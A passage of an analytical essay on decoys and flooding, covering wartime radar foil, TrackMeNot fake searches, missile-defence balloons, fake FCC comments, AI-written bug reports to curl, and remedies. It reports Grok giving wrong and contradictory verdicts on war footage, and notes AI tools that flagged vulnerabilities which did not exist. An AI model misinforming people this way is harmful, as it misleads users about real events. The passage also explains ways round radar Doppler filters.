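Flooding can also burden people whose beliefs it never changes. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey data showing that American election officials worry that AI-generated content will undermine trust in elections. An official who spends the week before a vote correcting false notices loses that time for other work, even if no voter believes the notices. The survey data do not measure how much time officials lose this way.

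### Does the alarm do damage?

Sceptics also argue that constant warnings about fakes may themselves lead people to doubt true reports. Good evidence for this comes from Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, who found that deepfake warnings made people doubt real videos. Labels can have a similar effect. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a paper on synthetic video, cites a study in which people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed AI had done all the work.

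A general warning may also do little good. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning. Warning them beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, and only the warning and debunking together eliminated it. However, the experiments measured trust in AI-generated information, which people can lose without losing trust in true news.

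More specific advice seems to avoid the problem. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that brief tips about particular visual flaws helped people spot fake images without making them more suspicious of real ones. The task was easier than judging posts in a news feed, because participants saw the images without headlines that might appeal to their existing beliefs.

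Alarm can even direct people towards more reliable sources. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 study by Thorson in which alarming coverage of misinformation, mostly blaming social media, lowered trust in news on those platforms but raised trust in print news. They expect any harm from alarm to be small compared with the long decline of trust in institutions, and acknowledge that the warnings before 2024 may have done some good.

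If a short warning can make people doubt a real video, as the sceptics' counter-charge holds, a flood of actual fakes might do the same, which would weaken the rest of their case. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, seeing a deepfake made participants rate all types of media as less credible, even after they learned that it was fake. But they saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not follow them up, so the doubt may have worn off quickly. A much larger analysis, covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people are good at spotting false news but tend to be too sceptical of true news.

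## Do observers learn to tell decoys from targets?

Observers who become stricter about decoys reject more of them but also reject more real targets, just as readers who reject false news may also doubt true news. Observers can avoid this trade-off only by finding a difference between the real item and the fakes. People disagree about how soon observers find one and whether AI will help them find it sooner. If observers always find one quickly, noise protects only those who need cover for a short time.

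### Foil after Hamburg

The Luftwaffe had no countermeasure ready when the RAF dropped foil over Hamburg in July 1943. Its first successful response relied on pilots to find the bombers by sight, not on telling them from foil on a radar screen.

Major Hajo Herrmann had proposed the method a month earlier. Single-seat day fighters would roam over the target and attack whatever they could see by the light of searchlights, flares and fires, instead of waiting for controllers to guide them by radar. Cloud lit from below was particularly useful because bombers showed up against it as dark shapes. When 653 aircraft attacked Cologne on the night of 3 July, his pilots shot down 12 of the 30 bombers the British lost. After Hamburg, the Luftwaffe expanded his unit into three wings and called the method Wilde Sau, or "wild boar".

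Controllers could still use radar to locate the bomber formation. They couldn't pick out individual bombers in the foil, but they could see where it was thickest, and the bombers dropping it had to be nearby. They directed the fighters there by radio.

Bomber Command's exceptionally low losses of late July lasted about a month. On the night of 23 August, it lost 56 bombers in a raid on Berlin, about 8% of the force, compared with 6% on missions to Hamburg before Window. Losses on some raids reached that level again in the autumn and winter. These figures don't show that Window had become useless, because Berlin was a longer flight over defended country and losses might have been even higher without the foil.

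Wild Boar was a stopgap. Its day fighters had few instruments for night flying, and many crashed or iced up once the autumn weather set in. The Luftwaffe gave up the method in the spring of 1944. By then it had a new airborne radar with a much longer wavelength, at which strips cut for the old sets hardly resonated.

The more lasting answer to foil was to measure speed. When an object moves towards a radar, its echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency, an effect called Doppler shift. The size of the shift is

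2 × speed towards the radar ÷ wavelength

Foil loses its forward speed soon after release and then drifts with the wind. At the Würzburg radar's wavelength of 54 centimetres, a bomber approaching at 100 metres per second shifts the echo's frequency by about 370 hertz, while foil drifting at 10 metres per second shifts it by 37. The best German filters let through only echoes shifted by 200 to 700 hertz, which correspond to speeds of roughly 54 to 190 metres per second. In the decoy model, such a filter brings the false-alarm rate *f* for foil close to zero, however many bundles the bombers drop. Germany had ordered 1,000 of these filters by January 1945, but only 40 or 50 were in use.

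The filter can also miss an aircraft that flies across the radar's line of sight, because the aircraft is not getting any closer and its echo shifts no more than the foil's does. In the example, the bomber's shift drops below 200 hertz once its course is more than about 57 degrees away from the direction of the radar. Pilots still use this by releasing foil and then turning side-on to the radar. Attackers can also aim a jammer at the foil, using a frequency that gives the reflection the shift of a moving aircraft, so that the foil passes the filter again. A deliberately noisy jamming signal can produce several false aircraft at once.

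Modern radars can usually filter chaff out, but a pilot with a missile approaching may need only a few seconds of confusion.

### Finding the fake searches

A search engine has a much easier task than a radar crew because it can keep every query for years, analyse them at leisure, and install any public privacy tool to see what its fakes look like. In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena tested how well such an engine could tell a user's real searches from the fake ones that the browser extension TrackMeNot adds to hide them.

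The researchers chose 60 people from the search logs that AOL had published in 2006. Each person's first two months of searches stood for the history that a search engine would already have. The researchers replayed the third month through browsers running TrackMeNot, which added fake searches. They also ran the extension separately for a week to collect 42,334 fake searches. They trained ordinary, freely available classification programs on the histories and these fake searches, then used the programs to sort the third month's searches into real and fake.

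On average, the programs found 48.88% of the real searches (*h* ≈ 0.49 in the decoy model) and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones (*f* = 0.0002). Suppose a user makes 100 real searches and TrackMeNot adds 900 fakes. At these rates, a program flags about 49 real searches and, on average, less than one fake, so a flagged search is almost certainly real. The 51 real searches it misses are still well hidden, since only about 5% of the unflagged searches are real.

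More fakes would hardly help. With 9,900 fakes, the program would wrongly flag about two, and 96% of the searches it flagged would still be real. Peddinti and Saxena tested this by simulating one user with TrackMeNot running at different speeds. Their most consistent program, logistic regression, found 56.25% of the real searches whether the extension sent 30 fakes an hour or ten a minute. More fakes did defeat a simpler program, naive Bayes, which did equally well at the lower rates but found almost no real searches at the two highest.

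The 48.88% is generous because it averages the best result from several programs, and a search engine would not know beforehand which program would do best. The programs found all of some users' searches but less than a tenth of others'. People who searched rarely were generally harder to expose because they had left little history for the programs to learn from.

The programs needed the user's own search history to work. When Peddinti and Saxena trained them on a different person's searches, the programs identified none of the real searches of the three users tested. Programs that grouped queries without labelled examples put real and fake ones together. Someone who ran TrackMeNot from the first day of a new account would therefore have had better cover than someone who installed it after years of searching.

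However, the researchers assumed that the search engine only observed searches. An engine that interfered could put rare words into its results pages, where TrackMeNot finds new terms, and watch for searches containing them. In a later attack, Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan separated some real searches from fakes by grouping queries related in meaning.

Language models could help both users and search engines. Programs could easily recognise TrackMeNot's fake searches by their words alone, and were less accurate when they also used the time of each search. A language model could write fake searches that suit the user's town and interests, or that follow an invented illness from the first symptom to the choice of a specialist. A search engine could use a similar model to judge whether a year of searches plausibly came from one person. The engine will probably keep the advantage against any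 widely used tool, because it can run the tool itself and produce as many labelled fakes as it wants.

### Balloons in space

Observers could identify foil because the air slowed it down. An intercontinental missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, where there is almost no air, so a light balloon released with it follows the same path at the same speed. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts this part of the flight at 20 to 30 minutes for a missile from North Korea to the continental United States. According to the National Academies, balloons begin to lag noticeably only when they fall to altitudes of 70 to 100 kilometres. From there the warhead reaches the ground in less than a minute, so a defender who waits for the air to separate the balloons from the warhead can protect only a small area.

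Even the atmosphere doesn't always help observers tell decoys from targets. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles tended to break up as they came down, and their debris and wobbling flight accidentally confused the American Patriot system.

An attacker can make balloons that look like a warhead to radar and infrared sensors. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty ones beside it. This second method is harder to counter, because the defender has no warhead shape to look for. The attacker can also give every object a different size, coating and temperature, so that the warhead doesn't stand out.

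The main American defence against such missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" designed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects about a minute before the collision, but only as points of light. Wright (2019) explains in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* that their shapes don't become visible until the last second or two. By then even a very hard turn would move the kill vehicle only about 20 metres, while the objects may be hundreds of metres apart. It therefore has to select its target earlier, by brightness and flicker, with whatever help it gets from radars on the ground and at sea.

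Weiner and Rocklin, in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, divide the possible errors into leakage, which is failing to shoot at a warhead, and false alarms, which are shots at decoys. These correspond to 1 − *h* and *f* in the decoy model. The American Physical Society's panel expects the defence to fire four or five interceptors at each object it can't identify. At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects, so *k* is 11. Suppose every volley hits. If one missile releases a warhead and 20 perfect decoys, the defence has an 11/21, or 52%, chance of hitting the warhead. If ten missiles do the same, there are 210 objects, and the chance of hitting any one warhead is about 5%.

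If better discrimination cut *f* to 0.1, the defence would fire at only about two of the 20 decoys from a single missile and would have interceptors to spare. Without that improvement, the defence needs four more interceptors, at about $70 million each, for every additional convincing balloon.

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reached a similar conclusion in a classified study for the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which builds these systems. An unclassified summary, *MDA Discrimination* (2010), became public through a freedom of information request in 2016, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. JASON concluded that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill could in principle field countermeasures that "the defense cannot handle at any reasonable marginal cost". The conclusion carries particular weight because the agency had given JASON full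 access to its information, which outside critics seldom have.

JASON also wrote that much remained to be learned about how practical such countermeasures were. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows what decoys North Korea has. The country has shown that it can deliberately break up a rocket stage, which would surround a warhead with debris. American intelligence predicted in 1999 that new missile powers would have simple decoys by the time they tested long-range missiles. But balloons that imitate a warhead may need a flight test, and without one an attacker can't be sure they will inflate, separate and look right. The physics favours such decoys, but no one has yet tried them in war.

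### What the intercept tests tested

The Pentagon's early experiments support the critics. In 1997 and 1998 it flew kill vehicles past groups of objects just to observe them, and the kill vehicles could not tell some of the decoys from the mock warhead. According to Wright, the Pentagon did not use those decoys again. The later tests used balloons that were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and the kill vehicle carried data on what each object would look like.

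| Test | Balloons released | Brightness compared with the mock warhead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1999 | One, 2.2 metres wide | About six times as bright |
| July and December 2001 | One, 1.7 metres wide | More than three times as bright |
| March 2002 | One large, two 0.6 metres wide | Large about three times as bright, small a half to a third |
| 2006 and 2007 | None | – |
| 2017 | One decoy | Clearly dimmer |

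In a missile defence test in July 2000, the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, said, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," and called this an unexpected problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody found out whether it could have told the decoy from the target.

It was sensible to begin with easy decoys, because these tests were mainly meant to find out whether one object could hit another at a closing speed of more than seven kilometres per second, which is difficult enough. By the American Physical Society's count, the system destroyed its target in 11 of 20 attempts between 1999 and 2023. The shipborne Aegis system, which mostly faces shorter-range missiles, had hit 40 targets in 49 attempts by January 2019, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense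 Intercept Flight Test Record* (2019). These hit rates are good evidence about steering, but we can't infer from them the value of *f* for a decoy that resembles the warhead.

The Pentagon has become fairly careful in its claims. Its independent test office, DOT&E, says in its review of the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the system can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". The review also acknowledges that tests and simulations have included only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures, and that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency builds targets to represent them. The Pentagon's claim is compatible with JASON's conclusion, because a simple countermeasure is one the defence can already handle.

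Missile-defense radars have made some progress. In a December 2023 test, a large floating radar with improved software "discriminated the target", according to the agency's account in The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. How impressive that is depends on how closely the other objects resembled the target. A newer radar in Alaska tracked a realistic long-range target in June 2025, but the interception was simulated.

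American planners are also looking for ways around the problem. The Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which raises *k* without changing *f*. It passed two tests last summer after motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* points out that interceptors in orbit could do more, because they could strike a missile while its engines are still burning and before it releases any decoys. For current missiles, this phase lasts only three to five minutes.

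Orbiting interceptors are part of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of interceptor parts, and flight tests should begin in 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that a first stage, due by 2028, would mainly connect existing systems to defend against small attacks. The first large tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Faster links would make it possible to compare data from several sensors, which should help with crude decoys but not with decoys that none of the sensors can distinguish from real targets.

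### Cameras and classifiers in Ukraine

Dummy weapons have fooled people in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The officials had reason to exaggerate, but their claim is plausible, since a launcher can drive away within minutes and a Russian crew that stopped to check might lose it.

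It is much less clear how well dummies work against software that recognises targets in drone images. Maurin, a former soldier who founded a decoy company, argues that deception should now aim at the whole automated chain, from the sensor through the classifier to the decision to fire. He suggests that a new kind of decoy may have a "window of first exposure" before the enemy has examples of it. Once the enemy has confirmed some as fakes and retrained the software, the software will recognise the rest. He expects that even a rejected decoy may use up some computing capacity or an analyst's time, but he calls these ideas hypotheses.

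His account of retraining fits the TrackMeNot results, where a week of known fakes was enough to recognise nearly all the others. But in war it is harder to know which items were fake. A search engine can run the extension itself and so label every example correctly. A drone unit that hits a wooden launcher sees an explosion and perhaps some burning wreckage. If it records a destroyed launcher, the next version of the software will learn to classify wooden launchers as real. Whether decoys keep working for days or for months may therefore depend more on whether somebody inspects the wreckage than on the software.

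Adding a second kind of sensor can expose a decoy without any retraining. A mannequin in a trench may have the outline of a soldier, but if it is unheated, a thermal camera will show that it lacks a soldier's body heat. The maker can add a heater, and the observer can then watch whether the figure moves. Each refinement makes the decoy more expensive, which matters if the maker wants to deploy many of them.

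A decoy's position can also give away information. A dummy launcher near a hidden real one may draw the missile meant for the real one, but an enemy who recognises the dummy has a good reason to search the surrounding woods, much as German controllers searched the thickest foil. An observer who learns to ignore dummies can also be fooled by a real launcher made to look like one. Russia already exploits this with its armed Gerberas. In the model, an observer fooled this way has lowered *f* but has also lowered *h* without noticing.

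### What the decoy and the observer each need

The table compares the cases by false-alarm rate. Only the TrackMeNot figure is a measurement, and the others are rough estimates from the evidence above.

| Decoy | What can give it away | False-alarm rate *f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foil against German radar, July 1943 | Nothing on the radar screen | Near 1 |
| Foil against a radar with a Doppler filter | Its low speed | Near 0, but high again if a jammer lights the foil |
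| TrackMeNot's searches | Their words, compared with the user's history | 0.0002 |
| Balloons in American intercept tests | A brightness known in advance | Near 0 |
| Balloons built to match the warhead | Air resistance, in the last minute | Possibly near 1 until then |
| Dummy weapons against image classifiers | Heat, movement, known examples | Unknown |

Decoys work best when the observer has one kind of sensor, little time and no way to find out afterwards which items were real. The kill vehicle in space has all three limitations. The search engine has only the text of the queries as evidence, but unlimited time and perfect feedback were enough for it to tell real queries from decoys. The Luftwaffe was in between. It could not improve its radars in a month, but its pilots could also search by eye, and it could count the bombers that crashed in Germany each night.

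How long someone needs to stay hidden matters just as much. Foil dropped to confuse radar only has to work until the bombers are home, but someone who hides a search about an illness may want it hidden for decades. The company that holds the log can try again to find it with each new generation of software.

AI should therefore reduce how long a decoy works most where examples of it are easy to get. Peddinti and Saxena collected their examples with one computer in a week. An American engineer who wants to train software to recognize North Korean decoy balloons may not see one until an attack.

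## Can checking keep pace with volume?

A filter that removes most false items can still let too many through if enough of them arrive. AI lets people write reports, comments and papers much faster than before. It also gives readers better filters, but those filters have to improve enough to offset the added volume.

Suppose a security team can check 20 reports a week but receives 100, five of which describe a genuine flaw. If it picks reports at random, it will find one of those five on average.

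Suppose the team also has a filter that keeps 90% of genuine reports and 20% of false ones. On average, 4.5 of the five genuine reports and 19 of the 95 false ones get through. The team can check 20 of these 23.5 reports, or about 85%, so it finds about 3.8 genuine flaws.

Then the volume rises to 1,000 reports, with the same five genuine ones. The filter still keeps 4.5 genuine reports, but it also keeps 199 of the 995 false ones. The team can check only 20 of these 203.5 reports, just under 10%, so it finds about 0.4 genuine flaws a week, fewer than when it picked at random from the original 100.

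If the false-alarm rate stays fixed, the number of false reports that get through grows in proportion to the volume, and a team with fixed hours falls behind. To get back to 3.8, this team would need to make about 173 checks a week or find a filter that lets through only 1.9% of false reports. Handling ten times the volume therefore takes nearly nine times the staff or a filter that lets through about a tenth the share of false reports.

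### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. It received 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

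A coalition of internet providers and trade groups paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. It hired six marketing companies to recruit supporters with prizes such as gift cards. The companies instead made up comments and signed them with real people's names. One company took the names from a data breach, Fortune (2021) reported. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules under fake names. Nobody has traced the source of another 1.6 million.

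The student's comments were plainly deliberate noise. The industry's comments are harder to classify, because the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. The companies wanted a large number of supporters, and their contractors wanted to be paid. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million four years after the comments were submitted.

A flood like this does less damage than its size suggests, because a public consultation isn't a vote. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read such comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American law doesn't require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. The substance of each distinct argument is what matters legally, so a million copies of a letter count for about as much as one. The copies can still bury the few comments with useful information,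 and they misrepresent the people whose names they carry.

Journalists pay attention to the total number of comments, and until recently anyone could inflate it. The government's comment website, regulations.gov, asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities they represented, and added any answer up to 999,999 to the public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants, when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September 2026. This solved the problem with almost no burden on anyone, because people had been able to inflate the count without writing the extra comments.

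In April 2022, the FCC added a test to its comment filing system meant to tell people from software, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC's Electronic Comment Filing System Undergoes Initial Upgrades* (2022). The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post written by an AI model, reports that a commercial AI detector found very few AI-written comments in two recent FCC proceedings. But one of those proceedings had drawn only 61 comments, and there is little reason to flood a consultation that so few people care about.

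### When every copy is different

Copies are quick to check because an official needs to read only one of them. In 2023 the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material received more than a million reports in one day, mostly because of a single viral meme. Kelley and colleagues recount that its staff could cope only because software grouped the copies, and they cite a fear that AI could produce the same volume with every image different.

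Tax officials have already faced a milder version of this with text. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes two proposals by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that drew unusually many comments. One, on a tax credit for clean hydrogen, drew 29,989, many based on templates from interest groups. The other, on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, drew 44,821, and some commenters said they had used AI. Officials explained that AI makes duplicates harder to find because it words each comment differently even when the point is the same. They have no way to identify AI-written comments, and in any case must consider every distinct comment, whoever or whatever wrote it.

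One person spending two minutes on each of 44,821 comments would need about 37 working weeks to read them all. If nine in ten were copies that software could group, the rest would take less than four weeks. Rewording the copies so that software couldn't group them would therefore add about eight months of reading but no new arguments.

IRS officials nevertheless said they had enough staff at the time and that the comments did not substantially delay either regulation. They have used software to find near-duplicates on only about five regulations, partly because setting it up can take longer than reading the comments by hand. A language model could group comments by argument instead of wording, and GAO used one to sort the public's suggestions for tax guidance into five themes. IRS lawyers have not yet decided whether AI analysis would satisfy their duty to consider what people write, and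 the agency still has no policy on mass or AI-written comments.

Checking who sent the comments is easier than reading them. Last year a proposal to encourage heat pumps over gas heaters in Southern California drew 20,000 hostile comments. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, reports that the air-quality agency behind the proposal became suspicious and that its director received an email thanking him for his "opposition". In the San Francisco area, a software company sent at least 85 form letters against a similar rule. San Francisco Chronicle reporters found ten people named on the letters who said they had not authorised them, according to Entangled Text's *AI software sent 85 fake letters opposing a California gas* (2026).

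An agency could do what those reporters did, using a random sample. If 5% of the comments use someone's name without permission, and the agency reaches 100 of the people named, it has a 99.4% chance of reaching at least one victim. The sample size needed is the same for 20,000 comments as for 20 million. Many people won't answer, and the sample can't identify forgeries outside it, but it can establish that a campaign has cheated. To find a comment that makes a unique argument, the agency would still have to go through every comment.

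Some floods contain no deception. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, which *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) attributes to ordinary people using AI to write them. If that is right, many of these people already had a grievance but found the form too much trouble. An agency that treated the extra complaints as noise would again leave those grievances unheard.

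### curl, from junk to too many real bugs

The best record of a small team under such a load comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, including phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago, has written about the load nearly every week.

From April 2019 curl paid people who reported security flaws. The scheme found 87 genuine flaws for just over $100,000, according to a secondhand account on the website CoClaw. By July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. Many of the others were written by AI and described flaws that did not exist. Three or four of the seven people on the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on each report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Since only about one report in twenty was genuine, the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each real flaw.

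These people wanted a reward or some credit, and submitting a report took almost no effort. Probably none of them wanted to bury curl's real bugs, but the effect on the team was much the same as if they had. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, and confirmed none of them (Stenberg, 2025, *Daniel's week*, 20 December).

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes several remedies Stenberg tried. He made people declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 he stopped paying rewards and moved the reports to GitHub, where curl's developers share their code. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that the move to GitHub was a mistake,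 and from 1 March people reported flaws through HackerOne again, still without pay.

The junk then all but disappeared. Stenberg attributes this to a change in tools, not to the end of the rewards. When someone asked online what the project had done, he answered, under his username bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of his posts, developers of Linux, Firefox, Django and dozens of other projects saw the same improvement, which the end of curl's rewards can't explain. Ending the rewards may still have sent some of curl's worst reporters elsewhere.

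About 15–16% of the reports now described confirmed vulnerabilities, three times the earlier share, and reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Together, these increases imply roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities. By late May more than one report a day was coming in, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he spent almost all his days on them. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. Honest contributors were also affected, and in June he apologised for having had too little time to review changes that other programmers had sent in, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026.

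A better filter would not have solved this, because the extra reports were worth reading. In the worked example, the genuine reports stay at five while the false ones multiply, but at curl the genuine ones multiplied too. Besides being checked, each genuine report needs a patch, a history of when the flaw arose and a public advisory.

The team also couldn't discard every report that looked AI-written, because it would have missed one of the worst flaws in curl for years. Someone at Anthropic reported that flaw on 15 September, having found it with the company's new scanning service. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward. That release, on 14 October, fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

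AI has also helped the maintainers directly. Over eight to ten months, AI tools run by them or on their behalf led to 200 to 300 fixes. AI reviewers also catch mistakes in new code before the maintainers merge it. Both leave fewer flaws for outsiders to report.

AI is much weaker at judging which problems matter. In November Anthropic's service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. An earlier scan by Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the team accepted one. Across both scans, the team accepted six of 50 as vulnerabilities. By November it had raised its bar for the lowest severity, which lowers the figure, but people still had to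 decide each case.

Still, 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real problem. They usually come with a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, which a developer can run to check the claim. Checking this used to be among the slowest parts of the work. So AI now helps a good deal in establishing whether a fault exists, but little in judging whether anyone will ever run into it.

Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this will give attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor ones. He calls the change a survival strategy and expects no relief for several months.

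### Papers and reviewers

Scientists have had a similar problem with papers. arXiv, a free website where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators. In October 2025 its computer science section announced that it would no longer take survey articles or position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Language models had made these easy to write, and hundreds of surveys were arriving each month, most of them little more than annotated lists of references. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting newcomers post with only a university email address, so many first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established author.

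These authors wanted publications, which help with jobs and promotion. Few were trying to hide anyone else's research. The rule on surveys shifts the work of checking from moderators to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also short of time.

Some of those reviewers have handed the job to AI. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest in machine learning, received more than 19,000 papers for its 2026 meeting. Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, examined the papers and about 76,000 reviews. It judged 21% of the reviews to be entirely AI-written, but only 1% of the papers. If the detector was roughly right, reviewers left the writing to AI more often than authors did, and some may not have read the papers they were reviewing.

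### Pictures from a war

Checking a picture is slower than checking a bug, because investigators can't test it by running a program. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, AI-generated scenes of destruction spread alongside real footage and old clips from other conflicts. Investigators who work from public material usually start by searching for earlier copies. They then compare buildings, roads and hills with satellite images to find where the picture was taken, and use shadows or weather to work out when. This can take hours, whereas making a convincing fake takes about a minute.

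Many people on X asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, instead. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok often gave wrong or contradictory answers. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Different replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran.

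A wrong verdict from a chatbot is worse than none for someone trying to work out what happened, because both sides of an argument can now quote one. The task was also hard, since hardly any reliable reports exist in the first hour after a strike, and a chatbot that draws on other posts will find the same rumours as the person asking. Newer models may well be better at recognising fakes, but they can't find confirmation that nobody has published yet.

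Investigators can collect footage that several independent people filmed from different angles, match it to a place, and publish what they have confirmed, without having to disprove every fake. The amount of work then depends much more on the number of events than on the number of fakes.

### What the remedies cost honest people

The table compares remedies for the flood of 1,000 reports, of which five are genuine and the team can check 20. Its assumptions are made up but plausible. A deposit drives away 90% of false reports and 20% of genuine ones, and the team then applies its old filter to the rest. People the team already knows send 20 of the reports, two of them genuine. A trustworthy digital signature appears on 30% of genuine reports and on no false ones.

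| Rule for choosing what to check | Genuine reports found, of five | Genuine reports lost before anyone looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick at random | 0.1 | 0 |
| Use the old filter | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Require a deposit, then filter | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Read only people the team knows | 2 | 3 |
| Read only signed reports | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Every remedy here works better than the filter alone, but each does so by keeping some honest people from reporting. The results in the last two rows would stay the same even if the false reports rose to a million, provided that flooders can't get a known name or a signature. Those rules are therefore attractive in a very large flood, but they are harsh on strangers with something true to report.

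**Deposits and fees** work best on people who are after money. curl's average reward was about $1,150. A careless reporter with a 5% chance of being right can expect about $57 per report, and AI makes each attempt nearly free. A deposit of a little over $60, forfeited when the report is false, would wipe out that gain, while a careful researcher who is right half the time would still expect about $545. But the terms matter, because about 43% of curl's reports earlier this year described a real bug that was not a vulnerability. Under a strict rule, those reporters would lose their deposits even though they had helped. When there is no reward, even a small deposit mostly deters volunteers.

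The organisers of the 2026 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence used a gentler version. They charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of its authors had another paper in the competition. Someone who submitted twenty papers would therefore pay for all of them.

Fees are less effective against a flooder with plenty of money. A one-dollar fee in 2017 would have tripled the price of each industry comment, from 49 cents to $1.49. A coalition of broadband companies could perhaps have afforded that, but the student probably could not have paid $7.7 million in fees. Few citizens could also be expected to accept paying to tell their government what they think of a rule.

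**Limits on new accounts and reputation** have a poor record in systems that depend on strangers. Bans failed at curl because new accounts were free. Making new accounts wait would stop that, but Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and his other posts on reporting show that most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent one before. Attackers can also get round an age limit by stockpiling accounts, as the suppliers behind the Moscow hashtag flood seem to have done. Reputation probably works better for deciding what to check first than for shutting people out, with a few checks each week set aside for newcomers.

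Stenberg now favours asking the sender to do more. His guide for reporters asks for a short explanation written by a person, a reproducer and, if possible, a patch. AI can supply the reproducer and often a draft of the patch, so these no longer take much effort, but they do make a false report easier to expose. Writing the explanation takes an honest reporter a few minutes. It may be harder for someone who writes poor English and used AI for that reason.

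Automated triage harms honest users least when it groups items without rejecting any. A person can still notice if software wrongly groups two complaints, but nobody sees a complaint that software has deleted. Some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), quoting Bloomberg. Using these systems to discard comments would be a mistake, because AI use is weak evidence of whether a comment is honest. The curl team would have missed most of its real bugs if it had discarded reports made with AI.

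**Provenance records** start from the true items. A camera or editing program computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since. Each later edit adds a signed entry. The check takes a computer a fraction of a second, so it keeps up with any volume. Ferrara prefers such records to detectors and watermarks, because compressing or re-editing a file can defeat a detector, and people can remove a watermark or use a model that never adds one. But a signature only establishes where a file came from. Someone can stage a scene in front of a signing camera, and most real footage of a war comes from ordinary phones and passes through apps that may discard the record. People who film soldiers may also have good reason not to sign their footage. If viewers came to treat every unsigned video as fake,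 they would dismiss what these witnesses recorded.

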